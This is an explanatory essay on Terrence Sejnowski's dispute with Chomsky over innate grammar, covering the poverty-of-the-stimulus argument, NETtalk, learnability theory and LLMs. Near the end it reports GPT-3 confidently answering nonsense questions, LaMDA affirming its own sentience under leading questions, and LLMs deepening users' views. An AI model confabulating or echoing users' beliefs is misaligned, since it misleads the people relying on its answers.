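# Terrence Sejnowski on Chomsky, innate grammar and what large language models show about language

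## What is the argument for innate grammar that Sejnowski disputes?

Noam Chomsky holds that children need some inborn grammar to learn a language. Terrence Sejnowski argues that the brain's architecture and its ways of learning are inborn, rather than grammar itself. He counts large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems, as evidence because they pick up grammar from text.

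Chomsky is the linguist whose *Syntactic Structures* (1957) and *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) shaped the modern study of grammar. Sejnowski is a computational neuroscientist who studies brains through mathematical models of networks of neurons. In 1985 he, David Ackley and Geoffrey Hinton published an early learning algorithm for networks with several layers. He later wrote *The Computational Brain* (1992) with the philosopher Patricia Churchland, and *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (2024). The dispute continues, and Grodzinsky (2026) contrasts Chomsky's dismissal of LLMs as "a false promise" with Hinton's view that neural networks handle language much better than anything Chomsky's school has produced.

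### The argument step by step

Chomsky's main argument has the name "poverty of the stimulus", which he gave it in 1980. The stimulus is the speech that a child hears. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, put the idea in a sentence: our experience falls far short of fixing what we know about our language, so our biology must supply much of the rest. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, an encyclopedia entry on the debate, lays the argument out as a schema, which runs roughly like this:

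1. Children come to know some particular fact about their language.
2. They have heard a certain body of speech, in certain situations.
3. They have general learning abilities, such as spotting patterns and drawing statistical inferences, which they also use outside language.
4. Those abilities, applied to that speech, would not deliver the fact.
5. So something inborn makes up the difference.
6. That inborn something serves language and nothing else.

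The argument depends mostly on the claim that general learning would fall short, because any finite set of sentences fits many different rules. If two rules both fit every sentence a child has heard, those sentences give the child no basis for choosing between them. If all children still choose the same rule, and it is the right one, something in them must favour it. Anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data is called an inductive bias.

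*Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011), which Chomsky co-wrote, describes honeybees that experimenters had allowed to forage only on a few sunny late afternoons. The experimenters then released them on a heavily overcast morning. The bees found the food, flew home and danced the correct direction relative to the sun, which they could not see and had never seen at that hour. Those afternoons could not have taught them where the sun is in the morning, so they must have had some innate knowledge of its path. Experimenters cannot limit a child's exposure to language in this way, so the argument about children has to rely on examples from grammar and estimates of what children hear.

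### The English yes/no question

The most famous example is how English speakers turn a statement into a question. "The man is happy" becomes "Is the man happy?" A child who hears many such pairs could settle on either of two rules, moving the first "is" to the front or moving the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give the same results on short sentences.

To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the main clause's "is" to the front, which gives "Is the man who is tall happy?" Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker accepts. To apply the correct rule, a speaker has to treat "the man who is tall" as a single unit, the subject, and skip the "is" inside it. Because the subject can grow without limit, no rule that only counts through the words will always find the right "is". In "The man who is taller than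 the man who is short is happy", for example, it is the third one.

Linguists call this structure dependence, meaning that grammatical rules refer to phrases within phrases, not to word order. Chomsky thought this principle held in all human languages. He also thought the first-"is" rule was simpler than the main-clause rule, because a learner needs only a sense of sequence to state it, while the main-clause rule requires concepts like "clause" and "subject". A learner with no preference for either rule should therefore try the simpler one first and form questions incorrectly.

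In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested children aged from three years two months to five years eleven months, using prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". None of the children made the mistake of moving the first "is", according to Legate and Yang's *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (2002). Legate and Yang add that a learner without a bias has to choose among far more than two rules. The short questions also fit "move the last auxiliary" (auxiliaries are verbs like "is", "has" and "can"), or even "move the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number". The last-auxiliary rule gives the right answer for the sentence about the tall man, so it takes a different sentence, such as "The man is sure that the soup is hot", to show that the rule is wrong.

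Berwick and colleagues restate the puzzle in terms of meaning, which makes it harder to explain away. One example is the question "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" It would make more sense to ask whether the hiker who was lost kept walking, but speakers understand the question only as being about a hiker who lost and whom somebody kept walking. A child who learned by guessing at likely meanings should have learned to accept the more sensible reading, which grammar rules out.

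In a related set of examples, the child has to learn that something is forbidden. Dupre notes that nobody turns "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell his car and?" Yet children mostly hear grammatical sentences and are seldom told which ones are ungrammatical. These cases seem more specific to language than the yes/no question does, because it is hard to think of anything like them elsewhere in the mind. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, answer that the puzzle may rest on a mistaken view of learning. If children learn constructions piece by piece from examples, they never form an overly broad rule that they would then have to restrict.

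### How often do children hear the deciding sentences?

Chomsky said in 1980 that a person might go through "much or all of his life" without meeting the evidence that separates the two question rules. Pullum and Scholz found a relevant case within the first fifteen questions in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text, and estimated that about 1 percent of questions were relevant. They found more in recorded speech to a two-year-old called Nina, such as "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" (The first-auxiliary rule would have moved "was" instead of "is".) A child in a poor American household hears perhaps 10 million words by the age of three. If utterances average four words and 30 percent are questions, the child hears 750,000 questions, including about 7,500 that could decide between the rules. Pullum and Scholz pointed out that even if this estimate were ten times too high, the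 child would still hear 750 of them.

Legate and Yang replied with a fuller count. Pullum and Scholz had taken Nina's sentences from the richest of 56 recordings. The full set contains 46,499 adult sentences, with fourteen deciding questions that begin with a word like "where" or "what" and no deciding yes/no questions. The recordings of another child, Adam, contain 20,372 sentences, with four deciding questions of the first kind and no yes/no ones.

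To judge whether so few questions could be enough, Legate and Yang compared them with the evidence for something else English-speaking children learn by about three, which is to stop leaving out subjects. Sentences with an empty "there" as subject supposedly teach them this, and make up about 1.2 percent of what adults say. The deciding questions Nina heard make up about 0.03 percent, a fortieth as much. If children learned both by counting examples, Legate and Yang argue, they should learn the question rule much later than they do.

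The two sides are closer on the numbers than their tone suggests. Nina's rate, applied to Pullum and Scholz's 750,000 questions, gives about 500 deciding examples by the age of three, not far below Pullum and Scholz's fallback figure of 750. Their real disagreement is over whether several hundred examples are enough, and Legate and Yang admit that nobody can yet name an absolute threshold. Legate and Yang's comparison with dropped subjects also assumes that children learn the question rule from deciding questions alone, but *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) raises the possibility that children infer it indirectly, from all the other patterns in English that depend on phrases.

 

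Lan, Chemla and Katzir explain in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* that counting sentences can underestimate or overestimate the evidence available to a learner. A learner might use evidence the linguist never thought to count, or might treat the few relevant sentences as noise. The better test would be to give an unbiased learner what a child hears and see what it learns, which is how neural networks came into the dispute.

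### Three claims that often pass for one

"Language is innate" can mean that children need some inborn structure to learn a language, that this structure is specific to language, or that it is a detailed universal grammar. The evidence for each claim is different.

Nobody now denies that learning a language requires some inborn structure, since kittens that grow up hearing English do not learn it. Dupre calls the blank slate incoherent and notes that Michael Tomasello, a leading critic of Chomsky, himself posits inborn systems for recognising patterns, reading other minds and cooperating. Deaf children in homes without a sign language provide direct evidence that children add something of their own. They invent gesture systems that share many structural properties with spoken languages, though they have no model to copy.

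Nativism here means the stronger view that language learning needs inborn structure specific to language. The deaf children's gestures do not establish this, because a general human tendency to organise things into hierarchies might produce the same result. The yes/no question alone does not establish it either, because even if children are born with a bias towards structure-dependent rules, they might use the same bias to plan an action or follow a tune. Lan and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether any inborn structure is specific to language, and ask only whether the speech children hear would justify what they learn.

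Chomsky and his followers hold that every child is born with knowledge or constraints specific to language, which they call universal grammar. Its proposed contents have shrunk over the decades. In the 1960s Chomsky credited the child with knowledge of which kinds of rule are possible and a way of ranking whole grammars against the evidence. By the 1980s he had replaced this with universal principles and a set of switches, or parameters. One switch settles whether a verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese, and a few sentences could be enough to set it. But it was hard to see how evolution could have given humans switches for languages they would never meet. Since the 1990s Chomsky has tried to reduce universal grammar to a single core operation, Merge, which joins two expressions into a larger one. Berwick and colleagues say they want to cut the language-specific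 part down, "ideally to a logical minimum", and they leave room for general learning, experience and physical law. An argument against a large, detailed universal grammar therefore counts more against Chomsky's position in 1965 than his position in 2011. Dupre cautions that linguists still have to show that so little machinery can explain what the older theories explained.

Sejnowski accepts the need for inborn structure but rejects the other two claims. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, write that their theory "is not a return to tabula rasa learning" and grant that the brain's architecture constrains what experience can build. They deny that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, comes with predispositions for particular subjects such as language. In *Are brains and AI converging?*, an excerpt from his 2024 book, Sejnowski likewise says Chomsky's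 "language organ" is spread across older systems for sensing and movement. He allows for inherited changes that made speech possible, among them a reshaped vocal tract and a gene that is silent in the part of the human cortex controlling the larynx. A nativist could fairly call these changes specific to speech, but they concern control of the voice, and the yes/no question is about grammar.

### Competence, performance and next-word training

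Chomsky separates competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it. Someone who gets lost in a long sentence still knows English grammar. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about competence, which linguists have to infer from performance, for instance from which sentences people accept. The distinction also gives Chomsky's side an objection to neural networks as theories of language. In *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) stress that such networks depend on actual language behaviour. But children's evidence about language also comes from other people's behaviour, so this dependence alone does not show that a network cannot learn grammar.

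An LLM learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in existing text. Given the words so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Training then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. Mathematically, this reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. Nobody has to label the subjects or clauses in the text. Developers can then fine-tune the network, which Sejnowski (2022) describes in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* as further training for particular tasks or to steer it away from offensive replies. If a network starts without any bias towards human grammar and still learns the main-clause rule, that would cast doubt on the claim that general learning is not enough. Lan and colleagues warn that researchers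 do not yet understand these networks well enough to be certain that they start without such a bias.

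## How does Sejnowski argue that grammar can be learned?

Sejnowski built his case over almost forty years. It began with a small network that learned to pronounce English, went on to a mathematical argument about brains that grow while they learn, and now rests mainly on LLMs.

### NETtalk and the rules of pronunciation

English spelling has rules and many exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but short in "have". In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network called NETtalk to turn letters into speech sounds without giving it any of the rules.

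NETtalk takes in seven letters at a time and is trained to output the sound of the middle one, using the three on either side as context. The text then shifts along by one letter. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one per letter plus three for punctuation and word boundaries. These connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units, for a total of 309 units and 18,629 adjustable weights. Each hidden or output unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up and produces a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the total. The weights start at small random values. After every word, a procedure called back-propagation compares the output with the correct sounds, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts that weight.

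One training text was 1,024 words of informal speech by a child in first grade. The network soon learned to separate vowels from consonants, but it babbled because it used the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant. After ten passes through the text its speech was understandable, and after fifty it got 95 percent of the sounds right. It got 78 percent right on the child's next 439 words, which it had not been trained on. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98 percent on the 1,000 most common English words, which are among the most irregular. With no further training it scored 77 percent on a dictionary of 20,012 words, and five passes through the dictionary raised that to 90 percent. It could not have memorised the dictionary, which took up nearly 2,000,000 bits, while Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated the storage capacity of their standard network at about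 80,000 bits.

In 2022, Sejnowski recalled that phonology books of the 1980s held hundreds of rules, each with hundreds of exceptions and often with further rules for the exceptions. NETtalk handled regular and irregular words with the same set of weights. This counts against Chomsky only indirectly. Theorists had judged how hard language is to learn by how hard it is to write down as rules, and NETtalk's performance suggested that this was unreliable. Sejnowski drew that conclusion about complexity measures taken from rule-based models in a 1986 panel statement, *Language Learning in Massively-Parallel Networks*.

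But NETtalk learned only pronunciation. In the same statement, Sejnowski wrote that it had no access to syntax or meaning, so it could not choose between the two pronunciations of "read". He added that grammar needs longer-range links between words. Yes/no questions show why, since the "is" of the main clause can be any number of words into the sentence, and no window of fixed size will always contain it. NETtalk also had help that children do not get with grammar. It received the correct answer for every letter, and its output units stood for ready-made features of speech sounds, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose these representations themselves and called them "innate", with the quotation marks. Nothing in the starting network was specific to English.

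### Had mathematics ruled out learning grammar?

Many cognitive scientists in the 1990s believed that it had. Quartz and Sejnowski thought this belief gave nativism much of its authority, and a large part of their 1997 article tries to refute it.

The belief goes back to work by Mark Gold in 1967. Gold imagined a learner with a list of every grammar of some type. The learner keeps the first grammar as long as it fits the incoming sentences, moves to the next when it fails, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right one. But the psychologist Steven Pinker estimated that even in an extremely simplified case, the learner might have to test around 10^100 grammars. The usual conclusion was that children must start with a far shorter list, which universal grammar would give them.

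Gold's standard was strict in one way and lax in another, since the learner had to find exactly the right grammar but could take forever. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a model that changed both conditions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's hypothesis must be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases, and the learner has to get there in a feasible amount of time. If it picks any hypothesis that fits all its examples, from a finite set *H*, a standard result says that this many examples are enough:

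*m* ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

With 10^100 grammars, and with ε and δ both at 5 percent, *m* is about 4,700. The number of examples is so small because it grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list. But the time needed to search the list grows with the length itself, which makes the task hopeless. Quartz and Sejnowski therefore say that the hard part of learning is finding a good set of hypotheses to begin with, not drawing inferences from the data.

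Valiant's standard may be too loose for this dispute, though, because a learner could get 95 percent of sentences right and still fail on every question that separates the two "is" rules. Those questions made up about 0.03 percent of what the child Nina heard.

It might seem that the learner should just be very flexible. Statisticians explain the cost of flexibility by splitting a learner's average squared error, apart from noise, into two parts:

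error = bias² + variance

Bias in this sense is the error that remains because the learner cannot represent the target well. Variance is the error that arises because the result depends on which examples the learner happened to see. A small network can represent few functions, so its bias is usually high. A large one can represent almost any function, so it needs a great many examples to rule out the wrong ones. Stuart Geman and colleagues suggested in 1992 that the best solution may be to build in the right restrictions deliberately, which is in effect what nativists propose.

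Quartz and Sejnowski reject that solution on biological grounds. Researchers had transplanted pieces of cortex and rerouted sensory nerves in animals, and found that how a region of cortex develops depends heavily on the input it gets. Children who lack the entire left hemisphere, which normally handles language, can still develop normal language if the damage came early enough.

Quartz and Sejnowski's alternative, which they call neural constructivism, is a network that starts small and adds units where it is still making errors. Its bias falls as it grows, and its variance stays limited if it grows slowly enough relative to its experience. Halbert White had proved that such a network can eventually learn essentially any mapping from inputs to outputs. Eric Baum had proved that networks able to add units can learn, in feasible time, anything that any algorithm can learn in feasible time.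 Quartz and Sejnowski argue that the brain's equivalent is the growth of dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive signals, and that activity coming in from the environment helps to direct this growth. The learner therefore builds its hypotheses as it learns instead of searching a list fixed in advance.

When they apply this to language, they separate two meanings of "syntax is unlearnable". It can mean that a learner restricted to one particular set of hypotheses will fail, or that every learner will fail whatever hypotheses it can form. The results in Gold's tradition, they argue, are all about restricted learners, and show only that somebody chose a poor set of hypotheses. The only results they knew of that covered every learner concerned cryptographic functions, and learning a grammar is nothing like breaking a code. (This was not quite right. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Valiant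 had shown, on standard cryptographic assumptions, that even the simplest class of formal grammars can be this hard. But that is a worst-case result, and human languages need not be anywhere near the worst case.)

Quartz and Sejnowski conclude that syntax therefore appears to be learnable, but this does not follow, because the lack of a proof that something is impossible does not show that it is possible. Their argument also does not match Chomsky's puzzle, which is why children choose the right rule over others that fit the same sentences. A learner that can build any hypothesis has more wrong rules to choose from. Starting with a small network does give the learner a preference for simple rules, since it will tend to find first whatever a small network can represent, but Chomsky thought that the wrong rule was the simpler one. Whether the main-clause rule is simple for a growing network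 depends on what its units compute, which Quartz and Sejnowski do not work out.

### Feldman's objection

The computer scientist Jerome Feldman made a related criticism in a commentary printed with the article. Children are seldom told what is ungrammatical, so a child who settled on a grammar that accepts every string of words would never hear a sentence that proved it wrong. Feldman considered the central question to be how children reject such over-general grammars, and he complained that Quartz and Sejnowski neither raised nor answered it. (Gold's own success with a wide class of languages depended on telling the learner which strings were ungrammatical, and the figure of 4,700 examples above is for a learner given the same information.) Feldman also pointed out that the theorems about growing networks cover only inputs of a fixed size, while a grammar has to accept sentences of any length.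 NETtalk had the same limitation, since its window was seven letters wide.

In their response, Quartz and Sejnowski conceded that the results on growing networks do not primarily concern grammar, and wrote that they were "still far from demonstrating that neural networks could learn syntax" under biologically realistic conditions. They said their only claim about grammar was that nobody had shown it to be impossible to learn. They also argued that speech had looked like poor evidence only because theorists had imagined such weak learners. In their reply on learning theory, they did not address the grammar that accepts everything.

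Another commentator, the linguist Derek Bickerton, thought the attack on Gold was misdirected, because few linguists cite Gold's paper and fewer understand it. That seems fair for Chomsky's own argument, which rests on examples like the yes/no question and not on a theorem. The 1997 article does remove a supposed mathematical obstacle, but it offers no network that has learned a grammar.

### Syntax and meaning from text

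In *The Deep Learning Revolution*, Sejnowski (2018) recounts a talk to a summer school in which he described a network that wrote captions for photographs, such as "A woman is throwing a frisbee in the park". The network had learned to put words in the right order, which he said had surprised everybody. Captions like this are a weak test of grammar because their subjects contain no clauses. By 2022, Sejnowski was saying that syntax had emerged in LLMs as the networks grew larger, and he took this as a sign that the field was on the right track. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had taken about a trillion times as much computing power as training NETtalk.

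LLMs also use a newer network design, the transformer, which takes in a whole sentence at once. Its self-attention mechanism strengthens the links between related words, even when they are far apart. Sejnowski had said in 1986 that grammar would need such long-range connections.

In the 2024 book, Sejnowski argues that predicting the next word teaches a network so much because, to predict better, it has to form internal models of how sentences are put together and what their words mean. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "are" is a better guess than "is", but a network that goes by the nearest noun will choose "is". Training therefore favours weights that keep track of the subject. He also mentions that researchers found an internal model of the board game Othello in a network trained on the game. His argument is a good reason to expect some grammar to emerge, but training rewards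 anything that predicts well, including shortcuts that work on most sentences, so we can't tell from this argument alone which rule a network has learned.

Sejnowski argues that meanings can be learned too. If words are bare symbols, any two different words are equally unlike each other. NETtalk represented letters this way, with one active unit for each. An LLM instead represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which it adjusts during training. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar lists, so "dog" lies closer to "cat" than to "Tuesday". The network then refines each word's representation using the surrounding words, their order and grammatical markers.

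The success of LLMs supports only part of his earlier case. Their developers fix the number of weights before training, so the networks do not grow. In 1997 Quartz and Sejnowski had recommended starting with a small network to avoid the problems of having too many weights. Sejnowski now says that very large networks generalise much better than statistical theory led people to expect. If he is right, the dilemma that neural constructivism was meant to solve was less serious than it looked. That would weaken both the argument for building restrictions into a learner and the argument that a learner has to grow.

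### What the child brings

Sejnowski's account of how children learn is quite different from his account of LLMs. Babies see, touch and move while they listen, and their brains form huge numbers of connections during the years when they acquire language. He suggests this combination may explain why ordinary talk at home is enough for a child to extract syntax. He says linguists who concluded that syntax is innate ignored how brains develop.

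Sejnowski does regard "evolved brain architectures and learning algorithms" as innate. These pick up physical and social structure in the world, and he calls them inductive biases. In 1997 Quartz and Sejnowski listed some candidates, including the cortex's basic circuitry, the speed at which nerves conduct signals, rates of learning, the organisation of the regions below the cortex and the order in which areas mature. Language appeared within the last few hundred thousand years, which Sejnowski considers too recent for evolution to have produced entirely new brain structures, though it had time to enlarge existing areas and put them to new use.

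None of this explains how bodily experience would teach a child the question rule. Part of the answer may be that a child who can see the tall man has a reason to treat "the man who is tall" as a unit, because the phrase picks out one person. But the child still has to discover that the question rule depends on that unit, and nothing in the scene shows this.

In the 2024 book, Sejnowski approaches the same issue through evolution. He recalls a panel at Rockefeller University at which Chomsky argued that humans must have evolved a unique "language organ". The biologist Sydney Brenner replied that evolution's solutions are often unintuitive. For example, he said, there might be a gene that suppresses language, which chimpanzees kept and humans blocked. Sejnowski concludes that Brenner was right, citing later work by Erich Jarvis, who compared the genomes of birds that learn complex songs with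 those of birds that do not. Jarvis found a gene that suppresses direct connections from a vocal centre in the brain to the areas that control the muscles of the song organ. In songbirds the gene is inactive in that centre, so the connections form. The same gene is inactive in the larynx area of the human cortex but not in the chimpanzee's.

Deaf people who sign use full grammars without the larynx, so control of the voice cannot be what makes grammar possible, though Brenner may well have been right about speech. In a 1997 commentary that supports the same conclusion, Bickerton wrote that children deprived of language early in life can later acquire its sounds and word forms but not its syntax.

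Sejnowski's other proposal comes closer to grammar. He thinks evolution reused brain loops that generate sequences of actions to generate sequences of words. These loops run between the cortex and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and he compares them to the way a transformer feeds each word it produces back in as input. But producing words in sequence does not amount to structure dependence. A 1991 theory by Patricia Greenfield, which Quartz and Sejnowski mention in their response to Bickerton, may provide a better link to grammar. It connects language to the ability of other primates to build things hierarchically, so a bias towards hierarchy would have a source outside language.

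### Do the pieces fit together?

Put together from these works, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution gave humans brain architectures and learning algorithms that favour some generalisations over others, but no grammar.
2. Children's brains build new circuits as they learn, so limits that apply to a fixed learner need not apply to them.
3. Children learn from what they see, do and share with other people as well as from the words they hear.
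4. LLMs learn to produce grammatical sentences from text, though nobody has written grammatical rules into them.
5. General learning can therefore extract grammar from language.
6. Children, who have richer experience and brains that grow, can do so too, and need no inborn grammar.

Sejnowski's argument is weakest where it moves from LLMs to children. His explanation of how children learn grammar relies on a body, senses and a long period of brain growth, but in 2022 he listed these among the things LLMs lacked. An LLM that learns grammar from text alone is therefore evidence that grammar can be learned, but not that children learn it through bodily experience. If anything, it suggests that bodily experience is unnecessary, at least for a learner with as much text as an LLM has.

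Sejnowski could reply that if text alone is enough to learn grammar, text plus bodily experience should be more than enough. This reply would work if children and LLMs were otherwise alike, but children hear far fewer words than LLMs read. Bodily experience therefore has to make up for the missing words, and studying LLMs trained only on text cannot test that part of his theory. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (2024) goes further and argues that what LLMs can do has only narrow relevance to how humans acquire language. That seems too strong if the question is whether any general learner could extract grammar from text, which Chomsky's side had doubted. It is much more plausible as a criticism of using LLMs to explain how children learn language.

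A more direct test would be to train two identical networks on the amount of speech a child hears, and give only one of them the sights and actions that go with it. If only that network learned the main-clause rule, the result would support Sejnowski's account of how children learn grammar in a way that LLMs cannot.

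## What did "The False Promise of ChatGPT" claim, and how do Sejnowski's views answer it?

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Chomsky published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the *New York Times* with Ian Roberts, a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull, then a director of AI at a technology company. They argued that LLMs differ so deeply from human minds that they have "ineradicable defects" (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They claimed that children learn grammar from very little data, and that LLMs predict without explaining and cannot tell possible languages from impossible ones. They also claimed that LLMs may misread sentences such as "John is too stubborn to talk to" and are morally indifferent.

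Sejnowski responded that month in an email to a machine-learning mailing list. Gary Marcus quotes parts of it in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, which defends the essay. Sejnowski wrote that he had always been impressed by Chomsky's ability to use "plausible arguments to make his case even when they were fallacious". He later answered the essay's example of a falling apple in a set of slides. His other relevant arguments come mostly from his 2022 paper on LLMs. The journal version appeared on February 17, 2023, 19 days before the essay, according to the Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023).

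### The child's "operating system"

Chomsky and colleagues say a young child builds a grammar unconsciously and quickly "from minuscule data", while ChatGPT needs hundreds of terabytes. They attribute the child's ability to an innate, genetically installed "operating system", which they say is completely different from a machine-learning program's.

Sejnowski agrees that children and LLMs learn differently, but he thinks comparing the mind to a computer misled the field. In the 2022 paper, he recalls a talk by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who claimed that the mind was a program running on the brain's hardware. When Patricia Churchland asked about cats, Fodor replied that the cat brain was running the cat program. Sejnowski objects that one computer can run many programs, whereas learning physically changes a brain, so researchers cannot study the program while ignoring the hardware.

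This is a fair criticism of the metaphor, but Chomsky's claim doesn't depend on the metaphor. A brain's initial wiring could favour some grammars over others whether or not anyone calls it a program.

### Can a system that predicts also explain?

"The False Promise of ChatGPT" uses a falling apple to distinguish description, prediction and explanation. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, that gravity is the cause, and that the apple would not have fallen without it. Chomsky and colleagues say machine learning offers description and prediction but posits no causal mechanisms or physical laws. They call prediction without explanation "pseudoscience", even when it is successful.

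In his slides *Brains and AI*, Sejnowski quotes the apple passage under the heading "What is Thinking?", above an exchange with GPT. He asked what would happen if he let go of an apple, and the model answered that it would fall because of gravity. It gave the same answer for any such object. When he asked what would happen without gravity, it answered that objects would not stay on the ground but float away. According to the agenda in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), he gave a keynote of the same title as the slides on March 25, 2024. The slide with the exchange comes after one thanking the audience, so he may not have shown it.

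GPT's answers contain everything Chomsky and his colleagues asked for: a prediction, a generalisation, a cause and a counterfactual (a statement about what would happen if things were different). If they meant that an LLM could not produce such statements, they were wrong. They may instead have meant that it produces them without any grasp of causes. Three answers about apples and gravity can't show whether it has that grasp, because both topics come up often in the training text. Marcus thought that the essay's examples were anecdotal and that Sejnowski's were no better. He added that ChatGPT's output was so variable that single examples proved little.

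Sejnowski had tried a counterfactual in the 2022 paper too. He told GPT-3 that it would consider such questions and answer as well as it could, then asked how many planets the solar system would have if Pluto were one. GPT-3 answered nine. It also answered that Pluto could become a planet if the criteria changed. This is weaker evidence than the apple exchange because the questions are about how astronomers classify Pluto, not cause and effect. When he asked why Pluto is not considered a planet, GPT-3 answered that Pluto does not meet the criteria, which doesn't explain why.

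Sejnowski's best reply to the essay is in his 2024 book, where he argues that a network trained to predict the next word must also learn the "underlying causal structure of the sentence". He suggests that a baby's brain may learn the causal structure of the world in a similar way, by predicting what will happen, acting and observing the result. If so, prediction is a route to explanation, and the essay was wrong to contrast them so sharply. But a baby can test its predictions by dropping things, whereas an LLM learning from text has only descriptions of such events. His account leaves open whether text is enough, since the causal structure of a sentence is not the same as that of the event it describes.

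In 2022 Sejnowski described a trained LLM as a precisely specified mathematical function and said that understanding how such functions can talk would be a good start on a new theory of intelligence. On this view, an LLM is something for scientists to explain, so it doesn't have to be a theory of language itself.

### Does an LLM only memorise?

The essay calls ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" and treats what it learns as mere memorisation. Sejnowski had already answered critics who said that LLMs parrot their training text. He argued that LLMs learn from far more text than their weights could store, so they have to form a compressed internal representation of it, which lets them give new answers to new questions.

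He compares this with the board game Go, which has about 10^170 possible positions, far more than the estimated 10^80 atoms in the universe. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion in 2017, played itself about 10^8 times and saw about 10^10 different positions. The fraction it saw was therefore

10^10 / 10^170 = 10^−160

AlphaGo could play well in positions it had never seen, because positions in real games are not random and it had learned their structure. Sejnowski thinks LLMs generalise from a finite set of sentences in a similar way.

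The AlphaGo comparison works against the charge of pure memorisation, although a network can generalise and still memorise some passages. It is less helpful against nativism, because AlphaGo's programmers gave it the rules of Go and it never had to work out which moves were legal. A nativist could say that universal grammar likewise restricts the possibilities for a child before learning starts.

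### Nonsense questions and the mirror hypothesis

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had interviewed GPT-3 and concluded that it was clueless. He asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3 gave a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also gave a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt.

Sejnowski repeated the questions with two different prompts. The first described GPT-3 only as a highly intelligent question-answering bot, and GPT-3 again answered as if the questions made sense, this time giving a Channel record of 10 hours and 33 minutes. The second added an instruction to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions. With that prompt, GPT-3 answered "Nonsense" to both questions but still correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona.

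In a further test he asked for reasons. GPT-3 called the question of how many angels fit on a pin nonsense because angels are not physical and take up no space. It also called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense, because ants vary in size. Sejnowski says people would consider these responses reasoned if a human had given them. The one about angels is good, but most people would just say that an ant is a few millimetres tall. (His prompt had asked for "nonsense" when a question had no clear answer, so the instruction is partly to blame.)

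Sejnowski drew on these tests and two other interviews to propose what he calls the mirror hypothesis, that an LLM's apparent intelligence reflects the intelligence of the person questioning it. In one interview, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas asked LaMDA, a Google model, about children in a playground and found that it could follow their social relations. In the other, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine asked LaMDA leading questions about whether it was sentient, and it supplied more and more evidence that it was. He calls this a reverse Turing test, because a person in the usual Turing test judges whether a machine can pass for human, but here the machine's answers reveal something about the person.

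Sejnowski proposed a formal test in which raters would score the intelligence of both the interviewer and the LLM, and he predicted that the scores would rise and fall together. The paper reports no results from such a test. Even a strong correlation could be explained more simply, because better questions give the LLM more information to work with.

Sejnowski used the same idea against the essay, writing in his email that "LLMs mirror the intelligence of the prompt". Marcus objected with a clear request that involved counting and sorting, for which ChatGPT got the details wrong. Nonsense questions may still get nonsense answers, but his example shows that a bad answer isn't always the questioner's fault. If defenders of the mirror hypothesis could blame every bad answer on the prompt, the hypothesis would be hard to disprove.

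The argument then turned to what errors can show. Hinton wrote to the same mailing list that ChatGPT had said a cat has four legs on its rear left side, and that a young adult with a learning disability had given him the same answer. Nobody would conclude from that answer that the person understood nothing. Marcus replied that correct answers can mislead too, since a broken clock is right twice a day without representing the time. This is close to the old problem of inferring competence from performance, and it weakens any argument based on a handful of chatbot replies.

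The mirror hypothesis also lends considerable support to Chomsky's criticism. Sejnowski writes that an LLM can take on any persona and will deepen any view its user holds passionately. Chomsky and colleagues complain that machine-learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round. A system that mirrors its users might well tell each of them what they already believe, including that the earth is flat.

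### The charge of moral indifference

Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to transform Mars so that humans could live there. ChatGPT summarised arguments on both sides and said that as an AI it had no personal perspective. Chomsky and colleagues compared its replies to "the banality of evil", because it took no position and shifted responsibility to its creators. They also cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and misogynistic messages in 2016 after internet trolls fed it offensive material. They argued that programmers can let such systems produce anything, as with Tay, or restrict them until they take no position, as with ChatGPT, but cannot give them moral principles to reason from.

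The Mars conversation is poor evidence for a limit on what LLMs can do, because the essay itself says that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted the chatbot. The restriction may also have been the right choice. Fortune (2023) reported the charge but remarked that keeping chatbots from making freewheeling decisions was probably for the best.

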